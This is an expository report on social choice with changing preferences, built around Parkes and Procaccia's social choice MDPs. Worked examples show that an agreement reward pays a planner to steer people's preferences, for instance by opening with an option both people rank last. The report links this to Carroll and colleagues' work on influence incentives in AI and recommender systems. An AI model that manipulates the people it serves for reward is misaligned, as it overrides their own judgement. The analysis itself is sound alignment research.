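# Social choice when preferences change: objectives that reward agreement and the incentive to steer people

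## Background: collective decisions that change what people want

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. Voting is the standard example, but the theory also covers committees, juries and planners who act on other people's behalf. Theorists usually take the preferences as given and use a rule to turn them into a choice. But many groups make decisions repeatedly, and each decision can affect what their members want later.

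*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) uses MoveOn, an American organisation that campaigns for political causes, as its running example. At the time, MoveOn had more than five million members and only a handful of staff. Ideally, the members' collective preferences directly determined its causes, and the staff acted on a cause very soon after picking it. The members' preferences would usually change after the staff campaigned for a cause, and this affected which cause to pick next. Suppose the staff choose health care over climate. The members spend two months reading and arguing about health care, and some who used to put climate first now put health care first. At the next decision, the staff find more support for health care than before, partly because of their own campaign.

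It is not necessarily wrong for a collective decision to change what people want. In another of Parkes and Procaccia's examples, several research groups share computers and must agree on which experiment to run next. The result of one experiment should change what everybody wants to run afterwards. Such changes become a problem when the decision-maker stands to gain from the change itself.

### Rankings, profiles and winners

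Take three members, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and three possible causes. Each member puts the causes in order, with no ties:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | climate | health | health |
| Second choice | health | climate | housing |
| Third choice | housing | housing | climate |

The table is a *preference profile*, the list of every person's ranking at one moment. Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so three people can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A *social choice function* is a rule that picks one alternative for each profile. One can think of it as a list of 216 winners, drawn up before anyone knows which profile will occur.

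A *unanimous winner* is an alternative that everyone ranks first. This profile has none, because Ana ranks climate first and the other two people rank health first. A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet, is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Health is a Condorcet winner because it beats climate by two votes to one and housing by three to none. A small change in Ana's preferences, swapping her top two causes, would make health a unanimous winner as well.

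A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose Ana ranks climate, health, housing; Ben ranks health, housing, climate; and Cleo ranks housing, climate, health. Climate beats health, health beats housing, and housing beats climate, each by two votes to one, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox.

*Pareto optimality* is a weaker test. An alternative fails it if everyone prefers the same other alternative, and a social choice function is Pareto optimal if it never picks an alternative that fails. In the table, housing fails because all three members prefer health, while climate passes because it is Ana's first choice. A function that always picks Ana's first choice is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is every other dictatorship. A function is *unanimous* if it picks the unanimous winner whenever there is one, and *Condorcet-consistent* if it does the same for Condorcet winners. Parkes and Procaccia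 note that any function that is Condorcet-consistent or Pareto optimal is also unanimous.

All of this uses *ordinal* information, meaning only the order in which people put things. A *cardinal utility* is a number for how much a person values an alternative. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh note in their survey that numbers let voters express more than rankings do but are harder to collect. The alternative with the highest total utility can change even when everyone's ranking stays the same. Suppose Ben's utilities for climate, health and housing are 5, 6 and 0, and Cleo's are 4, 6 and 5. Ana's ranking fits utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and it fits 10, 1 and 0 just as well. With the first set, health has the highest total, 21 against 19 for climate. With the second, climate has the highest total, 19 against 13 for health.

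People have long disagreed about whether such totals mean anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's had no meaning. Arrow also proved that no method of combining rankings over three or more alternatives can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Amartya Sen, by contrast, concluded from that theorem that rankings contain too little information for social decisions, and that a planner judging what is best for people may need welfare measures that are comparable between them. Anyone who wants to add up satisfactions, whether of different people or of one person at different times, has to agree with Sen at least about the need for comparable measures.

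### Decisions in sequence

The usual mathematical tool for decisions that affect later ones is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It models someone who acts repeatedly while circumstances change, partly by chance and partly because of that person's actions.

An advocacy group's volunteers may be either fresh or tired, and each condition is a *state*. In each period the organiser takes an *action*, either campaigning or letting the volunteers rest. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number measuring how well that period went. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, for example "campaign when fresh, rest when tired".

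Transitions can be random. *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of MIT course notes, gives the example of an unreliable old machine. Pressing "paint" on a clean object paints it with probability 0.8, leaves it clean with probability 0.1, and covers it in rusty dust with probability 0.1. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a poor choice of states can break this assumption. If volunteers recover more slowly after a third campaign in a row, the modeller has to split "tired" into finer states.

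The last component is the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward of 6 that arrives two periods from now counts as 6γ² today. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 every period forever and one that earns 2 would both have infinite totals, so comparing totals wouldn't show that the second is better. The MIT notes give two ways to understand γ. One is that most people would rather have money now than the same amount next week. The other is that the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each period, so its expected length is 1/(1 − γ) periods, which is two periods if γ is 0.5 and ten if γ is 0.9.

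The *value* V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the planner can expect from there on under the best policy. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

An action's total is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by probability. The value of the present state is the largest total among the available actions, and the best action is the one that gives it.

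Now put numbers on the volunteers. Campaigning with fresh volunteers earns 6 and leaves them tired. Campaigning with tired ones earns 1 and leaves them tired. Resting earns nothing and leaves them fresh. Let γ be 0.5, and try the policy of campaigning when fresh and resting when tired:

- V(fresh) = 6 + 0.5 × V(tired)
- V(tired) = 0 + 0.5 × V(fresh)

Substituting the lower line into the upper one gives V(fresh) = 6 + 0.25 × V(fresh), so V(fresh) = 8 and V(tired) = 4. This policy is optimal because the other action is worse in each state. Campaigning when tired gives 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is less than 4, and resting when fresh gives 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than 8.

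When volunteers are tired, the organiser gives up a certain reward of 1 and takes nothing, only because resting changes the state. An impatient organiser, with γ below 0.2, would keep campaigning. Few people would object to giving volunteers a rest, but a state can include anything that affects the reward, including what people want. The same calculation may then favour an action because of how it changes later preferences, which this report calls *steering*.

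### Fixed, outside-driven and decision-driven preferences

Whether steering is possible depends on why preferences change. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023), a survey of voting over time, distinguishes three cases. Preferences are "static" if they stay fixed. They are "non-adaptive" if they change for reasons unrelated to past decisions. For example, someone choosing restaurants for the week may prefer a place without meat on Fridays, whatever the group ate on Thursday. Preferences are "adaptive" if they change because of past decisions, as when a person does not want to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row.

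Consider an MDP whose state is the preference profile and whose reward depends only on the current profile and the alternative the planner picks. If preferences are fixed, tomorrow's profile equals today's. If they change for outside reasons, tomorrow's profile is uncertain, but its probabilities are the same for every action. In both cases, the future term in the Bellman equation is the same for every action, so the planner does best by picking the alternative with the highest immediate reward and has no reason to steer people's preferences. The planner can gain by giving up reward today for a profile that allows more reward later only if its decisions affect preferences, so that P(s′ | s, a) varies with a.

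Actual preferences are usually a mixture of the two cases. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift when people deal with AI systems, collects findings of both sorts. What people want can change over time even when their information and the outcomes stay the same, and acting on a preference can change it too, mostly where the preference was already weak or uncertain. The line between the cases can also depend on how we describe them. The diner who refuses to eat at the same place twice might have a stable taste for variety, in which case no preference has changed and the thing to rank is the whole week of dinners. The MoveOn member who comes to care more about health care than about climate is harder to redescribe in that way.

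### Voting over many rounds

An active field called *temporal voting* or *perpetual voting* studies groups that decide repeatedly. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) uses the field's typical example, a group of friends who choose a restaurant every week. If a third of them always want the same pizza place, and the rest all hate pizza but cannot agree on an alternative, counting each week's votes separately sends the group to the pizza place every time. Researchers look for rules that give every group of voters a fair share of the decisions over many rounds, in proportion to its size and to how often its members agree. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) explains one such standard, under which a quarter of the voters, if they agree with one another in twelve rounds, are entitled to at least three rounds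 with a winner that at least one of them approves.

Most of this work assumes that preferences are fixed or change for reasons other than the group's decisions. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, asks how much total satisfaction a group must give up to get fair shares, and assumes that the planner knows every round's preferences at the outset and chooses all the winners at once. In *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026), which concerns a stricter standard of fairness, approvals may differ from round to round, but voters do not change them in response to the winners. In other work, the planner learns the preferences one round at a time. Borodin and Lueger mention voters whose opinions evolve, but in their model an imaginary adversary picks the whole sequence of ballots and no ballot depends on earlier winners, so the planner may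 not know future preferences but cannot influence them.

Past decisions still matter in these models. A group that has lost for ten weeks may have a claim on the eleventh, and a planner may pass over this week's most popular restaurant to honour that claim. This gives the planner a reason to look beyond the present round, but not to change anyone's preferences. Among the work that Elkind and colleagues classify by how preferences change, they place only Parkes and Procaccia's model in the decision-driven class.

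### One person over time

The same problem can arise within one person. A student who wants to be a musician takes a job in a bank for a year, comes to like it, and at thirty is glad to have given up music. The student and the banker are the same person but would disagree about whether the job was a good idea. We can call each of them a *self*, meaning a person as they are while holding one particular set of preferences, and ask how a decision should weigh the selves against each other. Social choice theory has been applied within a single person before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists work from 1954 and 1985 that used Arrow's theorem in this way. Selves differ from the members of a committee, who exist whatever the committee decides, because a planner whose decisions change preferences helps to determine which selves will exist.

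Agreement is a natural goal for an advocacy group since, as Parkes and Procaccia point out, a campaign is much more powerful with millions of people united behind it. But a planner can reach agreement by choosing what people already want or by getting them to want what it has chosen, and an objective that rewards agreement rewards both equally. The question is whether the planner would still gain from steering people if it instead maximized the sum of their successive selves' satisfaction, the product, or the satisfaction of the worst-off self. If it would gain under all of these objectives, it may help to make unanimity a limit on what the planner is allowed to do rather than its goal.

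## A voting rule as a policy: the model of Parkes and Procaccia

Parkes and Procaccia combine preference profiles and Markov decision processes in a model they call a *social choice MDP*. Its states are preference profiles and its actions are the alternatives. In each period the planner observes the profile, picks an alternative and receives a reward. People may then change their rankings before the next period, partly in response to the pick.

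### How a profile changes

Each person has a *transition model*, a list of the probabilities of moving from any ranking to any other after each possible pick. Write s(i) for person i's ranking in profile s, and Pᵢ for that person's transition model. The probability that the group moves from profile s to profile s′ when the planner picks alternative a is a product with one factor for each of the n people:

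P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′(1) | s(1), a) × P₂(s′(2) | s(2), a) × … × Pₙ(s′(n) | s(n), a)

If a health campaign has a 0.5 chance of winning over one member and a 0.2 chance of winning over another, it has a 0.1 chance of winning over both.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if people change their minds independently once the planner has made a pick. A whole group can still move in the same direction, because everyone responds to the same campaign. But Ben cannot persuade Ana directly in this model. His ranking can affect hers only through the planner, whose pick may depend on the whole profile, including his ranking, and may change her mind. This is a considerable simplification for an organisation whose members argue about its campaigns.

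Parkes and Procaccia illustrate the formula with three people and two alternatives, x and y. With two alternatives, a person's first choice fixes the whole ranking, so "xyy" denotes the profile in which person 1 prefers x and persons 2 and 3 prefer y. When the planner picks x, persons 1 and 2 always reverse their preferences. If person 3 already prefers x, they continue to; if they prefer y, they switch to x with probability 0.5.

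Suppose the profile is xyy and the planner picks x. Person 1 moves to y, person 2 moves to x, and person 3 either stays with y or moves to x. The next profile is therefore yxx or yxy, each with probability 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Profile now | Next profile if the planner picks x |
|---|---|
| xxx | yyx |
| yyx | xxx |
| xyx | yxx |
| yxx | xyx |
| xxy | yyx or yyy, 0.5 each |
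| yyy | xxx or xxy, 0.5 each |
| xyy | yxx or yxy, 0.5 each |
| yxy | xyx or xyy, 0.5 each |

A full model would need a similar table for picking y. Few real people are as contrary as persons 1 and 2, but the example is a useful warning. If everyone starts out preferring x and the planner keeps picking it, two of the three people stop preferring x in the next period, prefer it again in the period after that, and keep alternating.

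### Policies and voting rules

When the states are profiles and the actions are alternatives, a policy assigns an alternative to every profile, so it is a social choice function. We can therefore calculate how much reward any voting rule would earn over time. We can also find the policy that earns the most and ask whether it would be acceptable as a voting rule. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, also treat policies as social choice functions, but their profiles contain utilities instead of rankings.

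Policies match social choice functions only if they ignore the past and do not randomise. A social choice function uses only the current profile, so it must pick the same winner whenever that profile recurs. It cannot give a turn to a minority that has lost ten times in a row, because the profile does not record who lost. Parkes and Procaccia note that a modeller could add some history to the state. Policies would then no longer coincide with social choice functions, and the usual standards for voting rules would need adapting to decisions that depend on history.

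An MDP without further constraints always has an optimal policy that does not use chance. With constraints, a planner can sometimes do better by randomising. But Parkes and Procaccia exclude randomised policies because the conditions they want to impose have no clear meaning for a rule that picks winners at random.

### What the planner is paid for

Social choice theorists usually compare voting rules by their properties, without specifying a quantity to maximise. A social choice MDP, however, needs a reward function. In the published version of their paper, Parkes and Procaccia describe the reward as "for the designer", so it need not measure how well the members are doing.

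In one of their examples, the designer has a favourite alternative a\* and gets a reward of 1 for picking it and 0 otherwise. Without constraints, the optimal policy is to pick a\* in every profile, whatever the members want. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The designer has no reason to steer the members' preferences, because a\* can be picked in every profile for the same reward.

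In the other example the designer wants consensus:

R(s, a) = 1 if a is a Condorcet winner in profile s, and 0 otherwise

A reward that the planner gets only for picking a consensus winner is an *agreement reward*. Parkes and Procaccia find it natural for MoveOn because unity makes a campaign stronger. Disagreement can also prevent MoveOn from endorsing a candidate, since a candidate needs two thirds of the members' votes, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders Just Got a Major Progressive Endorsement* (2016). Howard Dean led the 2004 vote with 44 percent and got no endorsement, while Bernie Sanders won one in 2016 with 78.6 percent of 340,665 votes, as MoveOn announced at the time.

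A Condorcet winner is a rather weak form of unity, however. An alternative that beats each rival by 51 votes to 49 gives the planner the same reward as one that everybody ranks first. Parkes and Procaccia mention two stricter notions that could replace the Condorcet winner in the formula: an alternative that a majority ranks first, and a unanimous winner. The choice greatly affects how often the planner can be rewarded. With three people and three causes, 204 of the 216 profiles have a Condorcet winner, but only 24 have a unanimous one. In the example with persons 1, 2 and 3, some alternative always has a majority, so a planner with the Condorcet reward can get 1 in every period by choosing that alternative. A planner rewarded only for unanimity gets nothing in six of the eight profiles.

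Parkes and Procaccia also imagine software that advises a party leader in the US Senate or House of Representatives. The leader wants the party's members to support a bill, but their positions keep shifting in response to polls and other decisions. The mathematics is the same as in the MoveOn example. However, MoveOn's staff are supposed to find out what the members want and act on it, whereas changing members' minds is part of a party leader's job. Few people would be surprised if the leader scheduled an unpopular vote early to win a later one.

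Boutilier and Procaccia, in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, reuse the model with a different reward and describe the accumulated reward as societal utility. Whether that description is fair depends on the reward. It would be absurd if the reward were for choosing the designer's favourite alternative, and if the reward is for agreement, it assumes that agreement is good for the people who agree, however they came to agree.

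### Axioms as constraints

A policy that maximizes the planner's reward may be a terrible voting rule, as in the example of the designer with a favourite alternative. Parkes and Procaccia therefore keep the reward but require the policy to satisfy an *axiom*. In social choice theory, an axiom is a condition on voting rules, such as unanimity, Condorcet consistency or Pareto optimality. The planner has to find the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the axiom.

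Some axioms are *local*, which means that one can check the policy's choice in each profile without looking at its choices in others. To impose a local axiom, the planner rules out the forbidden alternatives in each profile and solves the ordinary problem with the remaining options. For Condorcet consistency, the planner rules out everything except the Condorcet winner in profiles that have one, and nothing in the rest. Mathematically, this amounts to attaching a penalty to each forbidden choice that is large enough to outweigh any gain from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, a penalty of 10 is enough, because a choice can gain at most 1 immediately and 9 from all later rewards together.

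Three members rank three causes, health, housing and climate, and the designer wants to pick climate. Unanimity rules out climate in the 16 profiles where everyone ranks health first or everyone ranks housing first. Pareto optimality rules it out in 46 profiles, and Condorcet consistency in 136. Under each condition, the designer can pick climate in all the other profiles. So unanimity alone is a weak restriction, and a designer can satisfy it while ignoring the members in most profiles.

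A constraint can also give this designer a new reason to steer. Without an axiom, every profile was worth the same to the designer. Once unanimity applies, the designer gets no reward in those 16 profiles and so gains from keeping the members out of them, if any sequence of picks can do that.

Other axioms are *nonlocal*, meaning that whether a pick is acceptable depends on what the policy does in other profiles. For example, a policy may pick Ana's first choice in one profile, but if it does so in every profile, she is a dictator. *Nondictatorship* requires that no member is a dictator. *Ontoness* requires that every alternative wins in at least one profile.

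Under nonlocal axioms, there may be no policy that is best from every starting profile. Suppose that a designer with a favourite must use an onto policy, that there are only two alternatives, and that every profile is equally likely to come next whatever the designer picks. The designer must pick the other alternative in some profile, and one is enough. Doing so in profile s₁ loses the designer 1 if the group starts there, while doing so in s₂ loses 1 if the group starts in s₂, so neither policy is best from both. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy from one particular starting profile, which MoveOn could find out by asking its members.

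This makes nonlocal axioms easy to satisfy on paper, because a designer who knows the starting profile can make the sacrifice in a profile that the group will never reach. Parkes and Procaccia acknowledge that a policy can likewise count as nondictatorial while selecting one member's first choice in every profile that can occur. They leave open how to compute a policy that is nondictatorial when only the reachable profiles are considered.

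Kulkarni and Neth put their axioms on the reward function instead of the policy. A reward function scores every alternative in every profile, so it can satisfy conditions on how a group should rank alternatives as well as on which one should win. But a planner with such a reward function may still pick an alternative that everyone likes less than some other, for the sake of later rewards. Axioms on the policy, as in Parkes and Procaccia's approach, can forbid this directly.

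### Types and symmetry

The number of profiles is the main practical obstacle. There are m! ways to rank m alternatives (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so n people can produce (m!)ⁿ profiles. Twenty people ranking five causes can produce about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ profiles, and solving the Bellman equation means computing a value for each.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number by sorting people into *types*. Two people are of the same type if they have the same transition model, even if their current rankings differ. In the three-person example, persons 1 and 2 are of one type and person 3 is of another. MoveOn's staff might label members "moderate" or "progressive", add a few more features, and assume that members with the same features respond to campaigns the same way.

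If two people of the same type swap rankings, the group's prospects stay the same, so the planner only needs to know how many people of each type hold each ranking. In the example, xyx can be grouped with yxx, and xyy with yxy, which leaves six groups of profiles instead of eight separate profiles. The table of transitions confirms this. From either xyy or yxy, picking x leads to one of xyx and yxx with probability 0.5, and otherwise to one of xyy and yxy.

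Parkes and Procaccia also require the reward to be *anonymous*, meaning that it stays the same when people trade rankings. Both of their rewards are anonymous, since trading rankings doesn't change whether an alternative is a Condorcet winner. With such a reward, some optimal policy picks the same alternative for every profile in a group, and the planner can treat each group as a single state.

A hundred people of one type, with two alternatives, can have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ profiles, but these fall into only 101 groups, one for each possible number of people who prefer x.

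### What a planner can compute

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Parkes and Procaccia prove three tractability results, all of which assume an anonymous reward and hold the numbers of alternatives and types fixed while the number of people grows.

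The main theorem covers anonymous local axioms, which do not depend on people's names. An algorithm can find, in time polynomial in n, the best policy that satisfies such an axiom, and this policy is optimal from every starting profile. The theorem also covers combinations of these axioms, because combining them only lengthens the list of forbidden picks. The other two theorems cover ontoness and nondictatorship, and their policies are optimal only from the given starting profile.

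| Axiom | What it requires of the policy | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | pick an alternative that everyone ranks first | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | pick the Condorcet winner if there is one | yes |
| Pareto optimality | never pick an alternative if everyone prefers the same other one | yes |
| Ontoness | let every alternative win somewhere | yes, from a given start |
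| Nondictatorship | do not always follow the same person | yes, from a given start |
| Monotonicity | never penalise an alternative for rising in people's rankings | left open |
| Anonymity | treat all people alike | left open |
| Neutrality | treat all alternatives alike | left open |

To ensure ontoness, the algorithm reserves one profile for each alternative, finds the best policy that respects the reservations, and compares the results across all the reservations worth trying. A reserved profile can no longer be treated like the others in its group, so the algorithm splits each type by the rankings its members hold in that profile. This puts the reserved profile in a group of its own. With three causes, each reservation multiplies the number of types by at most six, so three reservations multiply it by at most 216, however many members the organisation has.

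The same method works for nondictatorship because symmetry rules out most of the possible dictators. It would fail if the algorithm had to rule out millions of them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben are of the same type and rank different causes first. If they swap rankings, a policy that treats the profiles in each group alike has to pick the same winner as before. If Ana were a dictator, the winner would change along with her first choice. So neither can be a dictator, and in an organisation where every type has at least two members, any optimal policy that respects the symmetry is nondictatorial. The algorithm has to search only when some type has a single member.

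Parkes and Procaccia consider the result on local axioms far more important than the other two, which they offer as a proof of concept. Even that result is less useful to MoveOn than it may seem. They argue that their assumptions suit an organisation with millions of members and few causes, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of causes. For n members, k types and m causes, their upper limit on the number of groups is (n + 1)^(k × m!). They call this limit far from tight, but the true count also grows quickly. Five million members of a single type form about five million groups if there are two causes, which a computer can handle, but about 2.6 × 10³¹ if there are three. The staff could reduce the latter number to about 97 million by rounding to whole percentages of the membership, but the answer would then be only approximate.

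### Where the transition models come from

All of these results take the transition models as an input. With three causes, one type's model contains 90 free probabilities, because each combination of the six current rankings and three possible picks needs five to describe which ranking comes next. With five causes it contains 71,400. Parkes and Procaccia suggest estimating the models using machine learning, hidden Markov models (a statistical method for inferring unobserved states from data), marketing research and psychology. They think that even a coarse division into a few types would improve on what organisations like MoveOn were doing, and that staff could refine it over time. Boutilier and Procaccia are more pessimistic and write that obtaining the models "may be difficult, or even impossible".

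Extra assumptions can reduce the number of probabilities needed. For a website that recommends one product at a time, Parkes and Procaccia find it plausible that a recommendation moves only that product up or down in a user's ranking. With five products, this assumption cuts the number of probabilities from 71,400 to 2,400.

The planner's harder problem is to predict how people would respond to each pick, including picks nobody has made yet. *Constructive Alignment* mentions models from political science that track gradual changes in people's positions. But the staff can't use a record of these changes to predict how a housing campaign would affect members who have only seen health campaigns. The direct way to find out is to run one, but by then the staff have already changed the preferences they were trying to predict.

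The model also assumes that the membership and the list of alternatives stay the same. Parkes and Procaccia think this is reasonable for MoveOn, where people come and go but the mix of types stays similar, and where broad issues such as the environment last for decades even if particular candidates do not. The model further assumes that the planner sees people's real rankings. Parkes and Procaccia set strategic voting aside because no reasonable voting rule can guarantee honest voting. Strategic voting would matter here, because a member who understood the planner's policy could misreport a ranking to affect later picks as well as the present one.

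### Rewards for changing preferences

Parkes and Procaccia take the reward as an input, as they do the transition models, and do not ask whether a planner should be rewarded for changing preferences. Their safeguards apply to each choice given the current preference profile. Condorcet consistency, for example, requires the same choice whether health became the Condorcet winner because members thought about it for themselves or because the staff campaigned for it for a year.

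The same is true of the reward for consensus. For the party leader, this may be what the user wants. For MoveOn, it is a serious omission, because the staff are supposed to answer to the members and the optimal policy may begin with picks that everyone dislikes if these lead to agreement later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point about early picks in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

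## How a reward for agreement pays for changing minds

We have to separate the changes of mind that a planner causes from those that would have happened anyway before we can see when it gains from opening with picks that everyone dislikes.

### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened without the planner. Their paper is about one person dealing with an AI system, but they suggest using the same model for a collective, and their definitions carry over if we replace the person's preferences with a preference profile. They assume that the planner has some way of doing nothing. The policy of doing nothing in every period is the *inaction policy*, and the definitions build on it:

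- The *natural evolution* of preferences is the probability distribution over sequences of profiles (s₀, s₁, s₂, …) under the inaction policy.
- A policy *influences* preferences if it leads to a different distribution over those sequences.
- An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences preferences.

Preferences can change under natural evolution. Suppose a member is about to lose interest in health care, but the staff's campaigns prevent this. The staff have influenced the member, even though the member's ranking stayed the same.

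Because of the word "every" in the last definition, an objective has no influence incentive if the planner can get just as much reward without influencing anyone. The planner may still influence people, because the objective gives it no reason not to.

An objective can have an influence incentive without giving the planner a reason to steer. Suppose the designer who is rewarded for picking a favourite alternative happens to change people's minds by picking it. Every optimal policy then influences them, so the objective has an influence incentive, yet the designer would make the same picks if nobody's mind could change. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include such side effects because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably harmless. Under a narrower definition by Everitt and colleagues, there is an incentive only if the planner could do better by also setting people's preferences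 directly. The designer could not, so it has no incentive in this sense. A planner with an agreement reward usually could, because it gains from the change of mind itself.

Doing nothing can be hard to define. MoveOn's staff could choose not to run a campaign, but a website has to show its visitors something. Researchers studying how social media algorithms amplify content have compared the algorithms with newest-first feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they still disagree about which comparison is right. The examples below avoid this problem by including an option that leaves everyone's preferences unchanged.

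### A pick that both people rank last

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues criticise earlier work on collective decisions with changing preferences for mostly ignoring the incentive to influence those preferences. Their example is Parkes and Procaccia's model, where the optimal policy may begin with widely disliked choices so that everyone agrees later. They add that utilitarian, Nash or Rawlsian objectives would not necessarily do better. Their criticism is cautious and includes no numbers, but an invented example with two people is enough to show that they are right.

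In each period, a planner picks one of three options. From best to worst, Ann ranks them x, y, z and Ben ranks them y, x, z. Picking x or y changes neither ranking, but picking z makes Ben adopt Ann's permanently. Perhaps z is a campaign that both expect to fail, and its failure makes Ben distrust his own judgement and defer to Ann. The planner gets a reward of 1 in each period when it picks an option both rank first, and 0 otherwise.

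At the start, Ann and Ben have different first choices, so no pick earns anything. After z they both rank x first, and the planner can earn 1 in every later period by picking x. The total is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). Here are some of the planner's options when γ is 0.9:

| Plan | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| x forever | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| x and y in turn | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
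| x once, z once, then x forever | 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 8.1 |
| z once, then x forever | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |

The planner therefore starts with the option that Ann and Ben both rank last. They would have kept disagreeing without the planner, but every optimal policy brings them to agree, so the objective has an influence incentive.

Most people would probably take turns, which gives Ann and Ben their favourites half the time each. The planner gets no reward for this, because while the two disagree, the reward is 0 for every pick, even z, the option both like least. The planner therefore gives up no reward by picking z, and even a very impatient planner picks it. With γ at 0.1, the total reward from picking z is only 0.11, which is still more than the 0 from taking turns.

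The planner would have less reason to steer people if it also received a reward c, between 0 and 1, for picking an option that only one of them ranks first. It could then earn a total of c/(1 − γ) by never steering, and it would start with z only if γ were greater than c. At c = 0.5, a planner with γ = 0.4 would not steer Ben, but one with γ = 0.9 would still start with z.

Parkes and Procaccia's consensus objective rewards the planner for choosing a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival by majority vote. With only two people, a majority requires both votes, so a Condorcet winner has to be everyone's first choice. In larger groups, Condorcet winners are far more common than unanimous first choices. If the group has a Condorcet winner and choosing it does not erode its support, the planner already receives a reward of 1 in every period and cannot gain by steering. Carroll and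 colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly to strict definitions of consensus and to groups that start out divided.

The axioms that Parkes and Procaccia use as constraints include Pareto optimality, unanimity and Condorcet consistency. Pareto optimality would forbid z here, and they write that MoveOn's members "would be outraged" if the organisation ever violated it. Unanimity and Condorcet consistency would allow z, because Ann and Ben's starting profile has neither a unanimous winner nor a Condorcet winner.

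### Backing whoever is harder to persuade

A planner can also steer without ever picking an option that everyone dislikes. Ann and Ben keep their first choices, but z is replaced with the option of running no campaign, which both still rank last and which changes nobody's mind. Campaigns now persuade people gradually. Each time the planner picks x while Ben prefers y, Ben adopts Ann's ranking with probability 0.2. Each time it picks y while Ann prefers x, Ann adopts Ben's ranking with probability 0.1. Once they agree, they stay in agreement as long as the planner picks their shared favourite.

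Let W be the value of repeating one campaign until it succeeds and then staying with the same option. The campaign earns nothing in the present period. With probability p it succeeds, and from the next period on the planner earns 1 per period, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) at that point. With probability 1 − p it fails and the planner is back where it started, with W ahead of it. So:

W = γ × [ p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) × W ]

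Moving the terms with W to one side gives W × (1 − γ(1 − p)) = γp/(1 − γ), and therefore:

W = γp / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p)))

With γ at 0.9, campaigning for x is worth 0.18/0.028, or about 6.43, and campaigning for y is worth 0.09/0.019, or about 4.74. If Ann and Ben agreed from the start, the planner would earn 10 in total. Winning Ben over to x takes five campaigns on average, and the delay lowers that total by about 3.57. Winning Ann over to y takes ten, which lowers it by about 5.26. Trying y once before switching to x is worth 6.11, less than campaigning for x from the start.

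The planner campaigns for x, Ann's first choice, because Ben is easier to persuade. How strongly they feel makes no difference, since the planner's reward depends only on whether they have the same first choice. It would still campaign for x if Ben's utility were 100 for y and 1 for x, while Ann's were 2 for x and 1 for y. A more patient planner would make the same choice, because the value of a campaign rises with p at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

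Being in a large majority may not protect people from being steered either. Suppose ninety-nine people in a group of a hundred prefer y. Each campaign for x independently converts each of them with probability 0.2, and those who convert do not change back. The hundredth person prefers x and cannot be moved. Unanimity on y is therefore impossible, so campaigning for y yields no reward. Campaigning for x until all ninety-nine have converted yields about 0.96, so the planner does that. With a Condorcet reward, it would pick y immediately and receive 10 in total. Under the unanimity reward, a member who understood the planner's policy would have good reason to stop listening to arguments.

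This kind of steering is hard to notice. Every pick is somebody's first choice, so a Pareto axiom allows all of them. Someone who saw only the picks could not tell whether the planner was trying to change Ben's mind over time or simply favored Ann.

The formula also applies to a disliked option that rarely changes a mind. Suppose z again stands for the failing campaign, but now converts Ben with probability 0.01 each time, and no other pick changes anyone's mind. Picking z until it works still has a positive value, about 0.83. On average, this takes a hundred picks of an option that both people rank last.

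### What the argument depends on

Steering benefits the planner in these examples because four conditions hold: the planner can affect preferences, it looks ahead, its reward depends on later preferences, and nothing else forbids steering. We can test each condition by removing it.

If no pick can change anyone's mind, p is 0 and so is the value of every campaign. Carroll and colleagues call preferences *uninfluenceable* when every policy leads to their natural evolution, and in that case no objective can have an influence incentive. A designer who merely assumes that preferences are fixed does not remove the incentive. A planner that learns by trial and error may still learn that picking z leads to more reward later, without any model of how the pick changes Ben's mind. Carroll and colleagues make this point about recommender systems, which learn how users' preferences respond in the same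 way they learn about the rest of their environment. Even a small effect on preferences can be enough to make influence worthwhile, as the example with a probability of 0.01 shows.

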